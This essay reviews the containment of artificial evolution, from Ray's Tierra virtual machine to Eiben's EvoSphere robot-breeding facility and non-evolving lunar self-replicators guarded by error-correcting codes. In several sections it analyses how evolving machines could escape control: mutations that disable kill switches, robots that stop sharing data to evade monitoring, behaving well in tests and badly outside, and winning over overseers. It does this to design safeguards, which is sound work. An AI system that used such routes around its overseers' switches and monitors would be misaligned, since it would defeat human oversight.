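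*Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), an article in Wired, describes a tool that the physicist Mark Ludwig published in late 1993 for ordinary personal computers. Some viruses already encrypted themselves and reshuffled their decryption code with each copy, so that antivirus software could not recognise them. Ludwig's tool let a virus pass on the arrangement that had escaped detection, and even exchange such "genes" with other viruses. In his tests, the modified viruses easily evaded the scanners of the time. This was a narrow form of evolution, because only the virus's disguise changed. But it was heritable variation under selection on an unmodified computer, so the brittleness of ordinary computer code was not a reliable barrier to evolution on its own.

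In *The Virtual Machine*, written in 1996, Ray says that his system provides "absolute security". That is a fair description of its protection against a Tierran program accidentally ending up on a computer that does not run Tierra. But the system is not secure against faults in the simulation software or against programmers, who can translate code from one machine language to another. Ray himself had translated a self-copying program into Tierran after writing it for a real computer.

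### How the design arose

Ray first planned to release self-copying programs into the memory of a real personal computer. According to *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992), Ray was going to isolate the computer, label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Carelessness or sabotage could still have let the programs reach the university's shared computers and, from there, the international networks. In November 1988 a student's program, the Internet Worm, had shown how fast a program could spread that way. Unlike the worm, Ray's programs would have evolved, and selection would have favoured those that were hardest to remove.

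In October 1989 Ray visited the artificial-life group at Los Alamos. Levy reports that two of its members, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one, so that the programs' code would not work anywhere else.

Ray's own account in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993) is different. He recalls that Langton, Farmer and others objected that machine code was too fragile to mutate. He responded by designing a sturdier computer, which he simulated because, as with aircraft, building every design in metal costs too much. He doesn't mention escape. Yet in his 1991 paper, written much closer to the events, he calls the threat of evolving viruses the "most urgent" reason for the virtual machine. Dibbell writes that Ray dropped the first plan for fear of an accidental release, but that the scientific benefit of the new one was even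 greater. These accounts are compatible if Ray rejected the real machine for safety and designed the virtual one to suit evolution. Safety was therefore one of several motives, even in the case that people cite as the model of containment.

### The network proposal

The original Tierra always stopped producing anything new after a long period of rich evolution. Ray thought that a larger and more varied environment might help. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he proposed linking copies of Tierra that would run in the background on thousands of volunteers' computers, using spare processor time. More of that time would be available at night, so programs might evolve to migrate around the planet each day to stay on its dark side. Ray hoped to set off a digital equivalent of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animal life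 that he dated to about 600 million years ago.

Ray's plan meant putting evolving programs on the internet, which the virtual machine was supposed to keep them away from. His solution was to give the programs a virtual network. When a program executed an instruction to send something, the simulation software would interpret the instruction and pass a message to another copy of Tierra, through channels that connected only such copies. The software would not evolve, and the programs could not detect or reach the real network. Ray compared this with email. He argued that email writers cannot be controlled and are sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm because the mail program treats them as data. The comparison now looks less reassuring than he intended, since email became a common route for malicious software once mail programs and their users began to run code that arrived in messages.

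Ray also planned hard limits on how much each program could send, to stop mutants from flooding the network. If traffic was still too heavy, he would take processor time from programs when they used the network, so that selection would favour those that used it less. Sun Microsystems hired an outside security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, known for tracking down the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the project.

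Ray (1995) reports in *A network experiment* that seven institutions offered about 130 workstations for a trial network, mainly so that Shimomura could experiment on it during a workshop, but Shimomura preferred not to do so there. Shimomura was more concerned about people than about escaping programs, because an outsider might design a program that competed well in Tierra while also using the volunteers' computers for another job, such as breaking codes. Ray answered that the extra work would put such a program at a disadvantage, just as bananas planted in a rainforest die. The participants agreed, however, that someone could keep such programs going by flooding the network with them. None of them thought that the evolving programs could realistically escape.

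The traffic problem did occur in small test networks in 1996, when requests for information about other machines grew a hundredfold or more during early evolution. Each program checked whether its information was recent enough, and mutations that damaged this check caused programs to send requests repeatedly. Ray's team made each request take ten processor cycles instead of one, and made it fatal for a program to send a new request while an earlier reply was still unread. Although the programs stayed inside the virtual machine, their requests added traffic to the real network.

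Ray told Dibbell that his explanation of the design "quiets the nervous people", although some of them still looked nervous. Danny Hillis, whose company had supported the work, expected the main obstacle to be political, because people would be reluctant to give any control of their computers to programs that did nothing for them. The evolutionary results were modest. The first network programs had two types of "cell", one for reproduction and one for sensing conditions on other machines. Ray reports in *Evolution of Complexity* that the sensing type split its work between two groups, making three types in all. Tierra's safety record therefore comes from very simple programs, and is little evidence of how well a virtual machine would contain complex ones.

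### Ray's argument for confinement

Ray turned the design into a general rule in *Living Together*, a section of his 1994 essay *Zen and the Art of Creating Life*. He argues that because evolution is selfish, any freely evolving artificial entity could endanger organic life. He concludes that people should keep all such entities in some kind of containment facility (for programs, the virtual machine), "at least until their real potential is well understood".

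Ray did not think a virtual machine was enough on its own. The interests of confined programs might still conflict with ours, and the programs could act on those interests through any equipment connected to the computer. He therefore wanted to restrict the peripheral devices available to evolving programs. His example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which military computers become conscious and use a peripheral device, nuclear weapons, to defend themselves when people try to turn them off. Even a program that isn't conscious could cause a flood without leaving its virtual machine if it evolved while connected to a factory valve.

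This restriction matters for robots because a robot's motors are peripheral devices. When researchers evolve a controller by testing candidate programs on a real robot, the programs cannot reproduce outside the computer, but they can move the robot. Ray's rule would permit this with a small wheeled robot in a pen, but presumably not with an excavator on a building site.

Hardware and "wetware" (artificial life made from chemicals) cannot be confined to a virtual machine, and Ray considered them more dangerous than programs. He urged researchers to move such work into specialised containment facilities as soon as a technology came close to self-replication. This timing is sensible because once a machine has begun to copy itself, a single escape may be enough to start a population outside. At the time, the only artificial replicators outside computers were some simple organic molecules with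 little capacity to evolve. Ray expected each new technology to need its own means of containment.

It is hard to know when a technology is approaching that point. Closure usually comes in stages that each look harmless, and Ray did not say how near a machine could come to full closure before it had to be contained.

Ray wanted to keep the benefits of evolution, and expected people to breed useful programs much as they breed cattle and dogs. In the network proposal, digital naturalists would explore the wild programs and capture promising ones for breeding. Before supplying a program to customers, breeders would "neuter" it so that it could not copy itself, and it would then run in an environment without mutations. Ray thought this would suit tasks such as pattern recognition, where people can check how well a program performs without understanding its code, just as a guard dog's owner can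 tell whether it barks at strangers without examining its brain.

Tierra's parasites show why neutered programs also have to be isolated. The 45-instruction parasite was in effect sterile, since it had lost its copying routine, but it still reproduced by using the routine in neighbouring programs. A neutered program would be safe on a customer's computer that contained no fertile programs, but perhaps not on one that did. Similarly, a robot without the equipment to build offspring might not be safe if it could get into a factory that had it.

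### Virtual first and virtual only

Ray's essay supports two different policies. One, "virtual first", keeps evolving replicators inside computers until people understand them well enough to release them. The other, "virtual only", keeps artificial evolution there permanently. Ray's words "at least until" allow for eventual release, but later in the essay he writes, "I prefer to see artificial evolution confined to the realm of cyberspace", where people could live with it safely and use it to improve their lives without replacing themselves.

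Ray stated this preference in reply to the colleagues who would have welcomed replacement, and it rests partly on how much he valued organic life, which more knowledge would not change. A replicator that people understood perfectly would meet his stated condition for release even if they knew it would displace the rainforest, but he would still have opposed releasing it.

The virtual-first policy needs a test for when confinement may end, and Ray did not provide one. Such a test would be hard to pass on his premise, because he thinks evolving replicators are dangerous as a result of selection favouring whatever reproduces. Further study will not change what selection favours, but it might show that a particular machine is harmless for another reason, such as being unable to reproduce without a component that only people can make. The policy also requires simulations to predict reliably how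 physical machines will behave, and a design often behaves differently once built.

Restricting evolution and reproduction to computers avoids both problems, but it rules out machines that adapt by evolving where they work, which is much of the appeal of evolving robots for distant or poorly understood environments. The products of evolution could still be used elsewhere, provided they can't evolve or reproduce there. Ray's programs would be neutered and then used outside the computer world in which they evolved. Similarly, engineers could evolve a robot's body and controller in simulation, then build the best design in a workshop and give it no means of copying itself. Ray also did not call for a ban on physical replicators, since his advice about special facilities assumes that some people would keep trying to make them.

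### Why researchers actually simulate

Most artificial evolution already takes place inside computers, though usually for more practical reasons than the one Ray gives. Lehman (2019) explains in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that robots usually evolve in simulation first because real-world trials can be slow, tedious and expensive, and may harm the robot, its surroundings or people nearby.

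Simulation can save time. Suppose an experiment has 100 robots in each generation and runs for 300 generations, for a total of 30,000 trials. If the researchers are evolving only a controller and each trial takes a minute, one real robot running continuously could finish in about three weeks. If they are evolving bodies, they must build each one. At four hours per body, a single 3D printer would need nearly 14 years. A simulation can run many of the trials at once without wearing out any motors.

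Lehman gives safety as one reason to use simulation, which he describes as a "protective buffer" between an evolved controller and the world. But he is mostly concerned with the harm a badly controlled robot might do while it learns, such as breaking a vase, whereas Ray worried about a population that reproduces beyond anyone's control. Simulation prevents both. A fence or an emergency stop button might be enough for the robot, but neither would be much use against a breeding population that had already spread.

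Researchers seem to use simulation mainly to save money and time, since they commonly transfer the best designs to real robots and sometimes continue the evolution there. Someone who wanted to keep evolution entirely virtual would refuse to do that. Others evolve controllers on physical robots from the start, because accurate simulators are hard to build. In nearly all of this work the robots cannot reproduce by themselves, so there is no runaway evolution for a simulation to contain. Ray is unusual in giving containment as a main reason for his design, and his programs did copy themselves.

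If robots became cheap and quick to build, the practical reasons for simulating evolution would weaken, but Ray's reason would become stronger, because a self-replicating machine also needs cheap, automatic construction. Laboratories that had simulated evolution to save money could then begin breeding physical robots without having decided that it was safe.

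## The case for physical evolution with reproduction kept in one place

Eiben and his co-authors want researchers to move evolution out of the computer, with safeguards designed in from the start. They accept that evolving robots could multiply, acquire harmful habits or come to dominate people. To limit these risks, they propose letting robots live and find mates in the physical world while a single facility builds all the offspring, so that people can end reproduction by closing it.

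### What physical evolution could offer

Eiben, in *Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021), gives the example of a robot for monitoring a remote rainforest. An engineer would not know whether it should have legs, wheels or both, or whether it should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush whatever is in its way. Evolution could try many combinations, including some that no engineer would think of.

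Eiben describes two ways of doing this, which carry different risks. The first resembles farm breeding. People supervise evolution in a mock-up of the forest, perhaps in a garden, which could be fenced. When a good enough robot appears, they stop, and a factory makes copies of it. In the second, robots keep evolving where they work. Eiben imagines a mission to make another planet habitable, where nobody could design the right bodies in advance and conditions might change. A facility on the planet would build new robots, which could not be fenced in, and a programmed preference for mates that do their jobs well would keep the population useful.

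The other hoped-for gain is scientific. Biologists have only one example of evolution to study, life on Earth, and they cannot run it again. In *Embodied artificial evolution*, Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012) propose populations of artificial bodies as a new kind of experiment that researchers could control and repeat, and hope to learn the minimum requirements for evolution and how likely it is. Software can help with these questions, but a programmer has to decide what physics to include, whereas in a physical experiment "the noise and the physics are for free". The biologist John Long has already used swimming robots to test a hypothesis about how early vertebrates evolved, but his team built each generation by hand, which took days to weeks and severely limited the number of generations.

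### Runaway evolution and the two switches

Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Things*, used the term "runaway evolution" for uncontrolled growth of an evolving population, possibly with new and unwanted traits. This could happen in the systems they envisaged, because individuals would reproduce without a central program controlling them, so the population could grow by itself. They thought it would be "highly irresponsible" to expose people to that risk.

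They first considered sealed laboratories, like those used to study dangerous germs. Sealing would reduce the risk but rule out many of the uses they had in mind, such as robot companions in homes, organisms that eat waste, and tiny medical robots inside the body. For these uses they asked for a kill switch, so that human supervisors could shut the system down. They also asked for a "freeze switch", which would stop further evolution once the machines had the required properties but leave them working. For example, cleaning robots that had become good enough at their job would keep cleaning but stop reproducing.

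They did not say how either switch would work, and its location matters a lot. If every robot carries its own off switch, built according to its genotype, a mutation can break the switch. The mutation makes no difference until people use the switch, but then only the robots with broken switches are left to breed. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. A switch on something that the robots need but do not inherit avoids this weakness.

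Over the next decade, Eiben and his co-authors moved towards a switch of that kind. The 2012 paper still described individuals that decide when and with whom to mate, but added that embodied evolution does not strictly require this. *Triangle of Life* (2013), a general scheme for robots that reproduce, allowed a 3D printer to make parts for a new robot, or self-propelled modules to join together to form one. In *The ARE Robot Fabricator* (2019), Hale, Buchanan and colleagues, including Eiben, rejected self-replicators and robotic versions of cell division, eggs and pregnancy "for reasons of ethics and safety". Two years later Eiben ruled out self-assembling modules too, because he wanted no robots that could reproduce anywhere without control.

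### How the EvoSphere works

The EvoSphere is Eiben's design for a habitat in which robots evolve under these restrictions. It has a birth clinic that builds robots, a nursery where they learn, and an arena where they live and work. Reproduction has two steps, mixing the parents' genotypes and then building the new body. Ellery and Eiben explain that the EvoSphere restricts only the second. The robots can produce any number of new genotypes, but each remains a file until the birth clinic builds a robot from it.

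A newly built robot inherits a controller from its parents that may not suit its body, so it first goes to the nursery. There it tries one controller after another while overhead cameras and external computers measure its performance. It cannot have offspring until it passes a test, and a robot that fails never reaches the arena. In the prototype that Eiben and colleagues were building in Amsterdam in 2022, an adult robot reproduces by sending its genotype to the birth clinic, under conditions that the researchers set.

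The nursery also saves time. Eiben supposes that a robot takes 12 hours to build, a new controller takes 10 seconds to compute and install, and each test lasts a minute. One facility would then need about 501 days to build and test 1,000 robots, but less than a day to test 1,000 controllers on a robot it had already built. It therefore makes sense to improve each robot's controller as much as possible before building another robot.

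Closing the birth clinic ends reproduction, and therefore evolution. Eiben calls the clinic a single point of failure for the robots and a safety switch for people. He would accept a few such facilities if people could control them all and shut them down. Eiben and his co-authors call this a kill switch, but in the terms of the 2011 paper it is closer to a freeze switch, because existing robots continue to operate. If the latest generation turns out to be dangerous, closing the clinic prevents more from being built, but people still have to catch or disable the ones outside, which is harder the more robots the clinic has already built.

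This arrangement resolves the objection to sealed laboratories for robots, since a companion robot can live in someone's home without being able to reproduce there. It does not help with the waste-eating organisms, because bacteria build their own offspring and a central facility cannot take over that job. The EvoSphere therefore works as a safeguard only while the machines it produces cannot copy themselves.

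### The Autonomous Robot Evolution project

Eiben and several British colleagues received a two-million-euro grant in 2018 to build an EvoSphere, according to an interview by Rijcken. The project, Autonomous Robot Evolution, involved universities in Bristol, York, Edinburgh and Amsterdam. Alan Winfield, one of the project's leaders, says in Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (2021), "What we're interested in is breeding robots," and compares the work to what farmers have done for millennia. A machine called the Robot Fabricator builds the robots, so they do not replicate themselves as the headline claims.

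Each robot consists of a plastic skeleton and a set of "organs". A 3D printer makes the skeleton in whatever shape has evolved. The organs are modules that people design and build in advance: a head containing the processor and battery, and a choice of sensors, wheels and joints. The genotype specifies which organs the robot has and where they go.

*Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot arm assembles the parts. The arm pushes the head into the skeleton while the skeleton is still stuck to the printer. It then grips the head, pulls the skeleton free and places it on a stand. It clips each organ to a matching point on the skeleton, draws a cable out of the organ and plugs it into the head. The finished robot receives its controller wirelessly. In the 2019 demonstration people had to move the skeleton and attach the wheels, but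 by 2023 the machinery could do the whole job.

The project also evolves robots in simulation. The virtual and physical populations share one genetic code, so a virtual robot and a physical robot can produce offspring together. The researchers can build the offspring, simulate it or both. Hale and colleagues expected hundreds of simulated generations to pass while one physical robot went through its tests, so they planned to give the physical results more weight.

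The results so far are modest. Angus and colleagues warn that theirs is not a successful system for others to copy. They had given every skeleton a ring around the head so that organs always had somewhere to attach. The printer had little room for anything beyond the ring at floor level, so evolution kept producing flat, ring-shaped robots. The head could connect to at most eight organs, and the power supply allowed only two joints in a row, which ruled out snakes and long limbs. One of the few interesting shapes had a wedge of plastic that nudged the robot around obstacles it could not sense.

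These limits frustrated the researchers, but they could also serve as a means of control. Whoever designs the fabricator and stocks its organ bank determines which bodies can evolve. If the bank contains no powered cutters, no robot will inherit one, although a robot might still do damage with a printed plastic wedge.

In 2024 the project reported an experiment that combined evolution in simulation with evolution of physical robots. Ten separate simulated populations produced 500 designs, and the researchers built five of them. Each robot explored an arena about two metres across and was scored on how many of its 64 floor tiles it visited. Mutated copies of the best then started the next round of simulation. After four rounds the team had built 20 robots. When the robots used the controllers they had evolved in simulation, performance rose from the first physical generation to the second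 and fell in the third, although the overall trend was upward. Each generation had only five robots, so this is weak evidence that the method works.

Printing a skeleton took about four hours on average, and attaching the organs took three to six minutes. The team expected to make about ten robots a week. The arm had no camera, so it could fail to grip an organ that someone had put slightly out of place. One mistake could spoil all the later steps, so a person had to watch.

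Few other laboratories have gone even this far. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) evolves robots in simulation and builds only the winning designs. *RoboBuilder* (2026) uses AI agents to design robots. Researchers assembled 135 of these robots by hand, and assembly, repairs and testing took about 240 hours.

The fabricator shows that one facility can build a varied population of robots from their genotypes. It has not been a serious test of the kill switch, because its robots cannot make a motor or a battery, and reproduction stops when people stop restocking the organs. Testing whether a central facility would contain robots that could build other robots would require making such robots, which the plan is meant to avoid.

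### Three controls and their weak points

In their 2021 paper on ethics, Eiben and colleagues combine the reproduction centre with two other controls, prediction and built-in values. The centre would let people count the robots, limit how many it builds each day, test new ones before release and stop production altogether. Prediction would warn people where evolution was heading. Robots can record what they sense, do and communicate in much more detail than animals can, and simulations could use these records. They admit that nobody can yet predict the evolution of robots in the real world, and that there may be fundamental limits to doing so, but argue that forecasts of weather and epidemics are useful without being exact. They take the idea of building in values from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, robots could be designed not to want to reproduce outside the centre.

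These controls have to work on a population that keeps changing, so Eiben and colleagues expect something like an arms race, in which people continually adjust the controls to stay ahead. They consider it conceivable but very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre. As a safeguard, they suggest controlling the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing their data and so escape monitoring. A compulsory recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would partly solve this. Built-in values could also change from one generation to the next, so the centre would need new technology to check that every newborn robot still had them.

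Robots could also escape control without any technical ability if people became fond of them. The robots might evolve big eyes, appealing sounds or an endearing way of moving, and people might then give them extra energy, let them reproduce or hesitate to use the kill switch. The robots would not have to intend this, because appealing features would spread if the robots that had them produced more offspring.

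This is the most convincing weakness, because it follows from how the centre works. When a centre builds the robots, selection favours those it copies most often, for whatever reason. In ZME Science, Emma Hart, another of the project's leaders, recommends a central system "with a human overseer equipped with a kill switch" as the most obvious and effective solution. The robots would then adapt to the overseer's feelings as part of their environment. Similarly, people have bred some dogs with flat faces because they like the look, although the dogs have trouble breathing.

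Safety tests face Ellen's objection that correction leaves in place whatever it cannot detect. A robot that behaves well in the nursery and badly outside will pass, and so will its offspring if they inherit the same tendency. The centre therefore controls the number of robots much more effectively than their behaviour.

### Who would be responsible

If a robot of the fortieth generation injures someone, investigators may find that nobody designed the part that caused the harm, whereas if a car's brakes fail, they can look for the person who designed or fitted them. People wrote the rules for mutation and crossover, but it is unclear how far they are responsible for the effects forty generations later. Eiben and colleagues call this a responsibility gap, meaning that someone should answer for a serious risk but it is not obvious who.

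To fill it, they use an account of human control by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The system must behave in line with human interests, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands how it works and why it matters morally. Eiben and colleagues think their controls go a long way towards meeting the first condition, because people could observe which robots the centre was producing and stop it if necessary. They concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second. Records would help, since the centre can log every robot's genotype and ancestry. It can also examine a new genotype and destroy it before building anything.

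A family tree shows where a harmful trait came from, but not who should have foreseen it. But a single centre makes this problem easier than Eiben and colleagues suggest, because someone has to run the centre and release its robots. The law could hold that operator responsible, much as it often holds owners responsible for their animals even though nobody designed them. Eiben and colleagues also want someone to be responsible for preventing accidents, not just for compensating people afterwards, and making an operator liable does not give the operator the understanding needed to prevent them.

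### Whether evolved robots would deserve protection

Eiben and colleagues also consider whether people would owe the robots anything. They say people might see an evolving population as a form of life because the robots reproduce, which is how biologists often distinguish living from non-living things, and because they are the product of evolution as well as human design. People might then feel obligations to them like those they feel towards whales, dolphins, dogs and cats. In that case, it might matter whether using the kill switch was more like turning off a machine or killing a living being.

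These reasons do not establish that the robots would deserve protection. Bacteria also reproduce and evolve, and hardly anyone objects to killing them with disinfectant. The obligations people feel towards dolphins and dogs seem to depend on those animals' ability to suffer and enjoy themselves, and a robot could evolve without either ability. The switch in the EvoSphere would prevent new robots without destroying existing ones, which is more like ending a breeding programme than killing an animal. The objection would be stronger if people wanted to preserve the population as a species, or if they had to destroy robots already at large.

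Eiben and colleagues are mostly describing what people may come to feel about the robots. Whether or not those feelings are justified, their practical worry is sound, because a supervisor who believes the robots are alive may wait too long to stop them.

### Distance and growth

A reproduction centre is easiest to control in a laboratory, where people supply the organs and can turn off the power. But robots that adapt without direct human oversight would be most useful in the deep sea, in caves and on other planets. Eiben suggests that a centre on another planet could turn soil and atmospheric gases into raw materials. With no people nearby, the robots would presumably have to bring it soil and repair it. Robots that could maintain every part of the centre might be close to being able to build a second one. If they could, the robots and the centre together would be a self-replicating system,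 even though no robot could copy itself. People on Earth could still send a signal to shut down the first centre, but the second might not have an off switch.

Ellery and Eiben raise a different objection, that a single centre removes the main attraction of self-replication. Their lunar machines would number about 1.6 million after 13 generations. A centre that builds c robots a week has built only c × t after t weeks, because its robots do not help to make more. At the Autonomous Robot Evolution project's rate of ten a week, building 1.6 million robots would take about 3,000 years. A thousand centres could do it in three, but people would first have to build them all and then guard a thousand switches. If the centres built more centres, both the number of robots and the danger would again grow exponentially.

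This objection is decisive for an industry on the Moon, and Ellery and Eiben conclude that full centralisation is not practical there. It is much weaker against using evolution to design robots, because a population can evolve without growing as long as new robots keep replacing old ones. Hale and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which a robot arm built 100 simple robots for each evolutionary run. A centre that made ten a week could build that many in ten weeks. Harder tasks may need thousands of robots, so slow production is still a handicap, but a faster printer would help without giving up the switch.

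This explains how Eiben could choose a single facility in his 2019 paper on the fabricator and call one impractical in his paper with Ellery the same year. A central facility can supply the variety that evolution needs. The lunar factory needs many copies but has no use for variety, so he and Ellery would allow self-replication on the Moon while preventing evolution.

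## The case for machines that copy themselves but cannot evolve

Engineers may want machines to multiply without wanting them to evolve. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson about an "egg machine" whose descendants would build cities, launch spacecraft and raise chickens. Dyson thought such machines could solve humanity's economic problems or, if people used them unwisely, lead quickly to ecological disaster. All the benefits he listed come from the number of machines, and none requires their stored specification to change.

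To build machines that replicate but cannot evolve, as Ellery and Eiben propose, engineers have to keep the specification the same in every copy. They also have to limit the number of machines, because even perfect copies could multiply until they had used up everything within reach.

### The lunar design

Ellery and Eiben classify populations of machines by where production takes place and whether the copies vary:

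| | One central facility | Production by the machines themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical copies** | Conventional factory | Self-replicators that do not evolve |
| **Varied copies** | EvoSphere | Self-replicators that evolve |

They choose self-replicators that do not evolve. Because these machines copy themselves, closing a single factory would not stop their production. They model their safeguards on the Royal Navy's layered air defence, a lesson of the Falklands War. An attacker that gets past the fighter aircraft still faces long-range missiles, then short-range missiles, then guns.

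Two of the layers limit the machines' numbers by withholding materials. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so people would ship salt from Earth and could stop the shipments. Without salt, the machines could not renew the molten bath in which they turn ore into metal, or make transparent glass, silicone plastics or strong magnets for their motors. The second layer would control access to a mine near the Moon's south pole, where asteroid metal would supply tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. Machines that lost access to the mine could not make tool steel, some magnets or light sensors.

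Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars. Because the design reuses its chemicals, withholding salt would also stop growth much sooner than it stopped the existing machines, which could presumably keep working for some time on the salt they already had.

Other layers limit how a machine can change during its lifetime. The controller would be a neural network, a set of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. Engineers would train it in advance and then fix the weights so the machine could not learn on the Moon. But the machines would print the network's circuits themselves, and small differences between printed parts mean each circuit needs fine-tuning, which also changes the weights. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary and do not resolve it. They would also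 let the machines receive messages but not send them to one another, which would stop them from pooling their computing power.

To prevent changes from passing down the generations, they rely on error-correcting codes.

### Copying without errors

A machine's specification is a long string of bits, each a one or a zero. When a parent copies the string for its offspring, radiation or a faulty part may flip a bit. An error-correcting code adds extra bits that a simple circuit can use to recover the original string.

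The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. A 1 becomes 111, and if one bit flips to give 101, the vote still gives 1. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three bits flip. If each bit flips with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong result is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, this probability is about three in a trillion. Storing three copies takes three times as much memory. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, like the five computers aboard the Space Shuttle, so that three would have to be wrong at once for an error to get through.

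A parity bit takes much less storage. It is one extra bit that makes the total number of ones even. The block 1011 has three ones, so its parity bit is 1 and the machine stores 10111. If any single bit flips, the number of ones becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. If two bits flip, the number of ones stays even, so the check misses the error.

The Hamming (7,4) code locates the error by adding three parity bits to every four bits of data. Number the places in the block from 1 to 7. The data go in places 3, 5, 6 and 7. The parity bits go in places 1, 2 and 4, and make the number of ones even in each of these groups:

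- places 1, 3, 5 and 7
- places 2, 3, 6 and 7
- places 4, 5, 6 and 7

The data 1011 become 0110011. Suppose the fifth bit flips, giving 0110111. The groups that start at places 1 and 4 have three ones each, so they fail the check, while the group that starts at place 2 passes. Adding the starting places of the failed groups gives 1 + 4 = 5, the place of the error, so the circuit flips that bit back.

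The code uses seven bits where triple storage would use twelve, but it fails if two bits in a block flip. If the errors are in places 1 and 2, the circuit adds 1 and 2 and flips the bit in place 3, which was correct. One more parity bit, covering the whole block, lets the circuit detect two errors but not locate them. This may be enough for safety, because a parent that cannot repair a copy can scrap it.

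Engineers can also put one error-correcting code inside another, as they do for data that spacecraft send to Earth. Ellery and Eiben point out that engineers could repeat this to make the error rate as low as they wanted. The resources needed grow steadily with each step, while the error rate falls exponentially.

### How many copies would differ

Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error in 10^9 bits, but they would like one in 10^15 for their machines. An illustration with hypothetical numbers shows why the difference matters.

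Let the specification be a billion bits long. At one uncorrected error per 10^9 bits copied, a copy would contain one error on average, and about 63 per cent of copies would contain at least one. At one per 10^15, the chance that a copy contains a change is

10^9 × 10^−15 = 10^−6

or one in a million. Growing from one machine to 1.6 million takes about 1.6 million copies, so the expected number of new alterations is about 1.6, and the chance of at least one is about 80 per cent.

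Most altered machines would fail. But every later descendant would inherit a harmless change, so if all the changes were harmless, the final population would contain about 14 altered machines on average instead of 1.6. However, two-thirds of the copying takes place in the thirteenth and last generation, so a limit on generations would stop most new mutants from reproducing, unless the change had broken the limit.

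Another layer of coding that misses only one in a thousand of the remaining errors would cut the expected number of new alterations from 1.6 to 0.0016, or about one for every 600 such industries. Storing the protected specification three times and taking a majority vote would, in theory, reduce it much further, to about 5 × 10^−15.

That last figure is not credible as a forecast because it assumes that errors in the three copies are independent. A worn copying head or a faulty voting circuit could spoil all three at once. With random errors so rare, shared faults like these would probably cause nearly all the remaining changes.

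Redundancy also takes up room. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers core rope memory, a reliable type already used in space. A wire threaded through a magnetic ring stores a 1, and a wire passing around the ring stores a 0. This memory holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, so a billion bits would fill 400 cubic metres, about six large shipping containers, and five copies would fill thirty. A practical lunar machine would need denser memory or a much shorter specification. A shorter specification would also reduce the number of bits that could contain errors.

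### Counting the generations

Ellery adds a limit on reproduction modeled on human cells. Telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, get shorter at each division, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Biologists call this the Hayflick limit.

A row of blank memory cells would form a tail on the machine's specification. Before each round of copying, the parent would physically remove one memory cell from its own tail, then give its offspring tails of the same shortened length. Copying would stop when the tail ran out. The parent's tail has to shorten too because the parent survives copying, unlike a dividing biological cell, and could otherwise keep building forever. With 13 memory cells and two offspring per machine in each generation, the population would stop growing at about 1.6 million, and one extra memory cell would triple that limit.

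The weak point is the limit on the number of offspring. To make two with identical tails, the machine needs a second counter, and if that counter sticks, the machine will keep building offspring, which Ellery compares to cancer. Making one offspring per generation would avoid the second counter, but the population would take 20 or 21 generations to reach the same size.

As a backup, he proposes a computer virus that ruins the weights of a machine's neural networks if the machine begins a third offspring. He prefers that the virus install weights that make a network do nothing except output its own weights. Setting all the weights to zero would cut every connection, but metal sometimes grows tiny whiskers, which might join the circuits up again.

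### Designs that break when they change

Freitas and Merkle want replicators to be "inherently safe", meaning they cannot survive mutation or evolve, and do not compete with living things for resources. They recommend two main methods. In a broadcast architecture, the machine has no complete blueprint and builds by following instructions from an external transmitter. There is then no stored blueprint for a mutation to alter, and replication stops when the transmitter does. In a vitamin architecture, the machine depends on essential materials or parts that people supply. Salt plays this role on the Moon, but an artificial substance would be safer because no machine could find a natural deposit of it.

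A machine that carries its own blueprint could compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the blueprint, and stop building if the result was wrong. Encrypting the blueprint could also make errors fatal, because with the right kind of cipher, one wrong bit scrambles the decrypted blueprint. A machine could combine encryption with error correction, so that it repaired the errors it could and any that remained ruined the copy.

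Some evidence suggests that replication without evolution is possible. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, which indicate that a program may be able to copy itself even though every possible mutation would stop it from reproducing. Freitas and Merkle report Tim Taylor's argument that the more of the copying procedure a replicator carries in its own specification, the more likely a mutation is to disrupt that procedure. This is only a tendency, since one flipped bit in Tierra, a similar computer world, produced a successful parasite. But Ray had designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation, and an engineer who wanted to prevent evolution would design a language in which mutations usually stop a program from copying itself.

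The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, gives a reason to expect human designs to be brittle. People design in large leaps of thought, while an organism evolves through many small changes, each of which left it able to live. Small changes are therefore much more likely to work in an organism than in a human design. If he is right, a machine that evolved through small mutations would be unusually good at surviving more of them. This counts against a plausible compromise, in which engineers evolve a good machine in simulation and then let it copy itself in the field with evolution switched off.

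Freitas and Merkle would also prevent machines from mixing or exchanging designs. Merkle had advised in 1989 against giving artificial replicators any form of sex, noting that even bacteria swap DNA, which helps them evolve.

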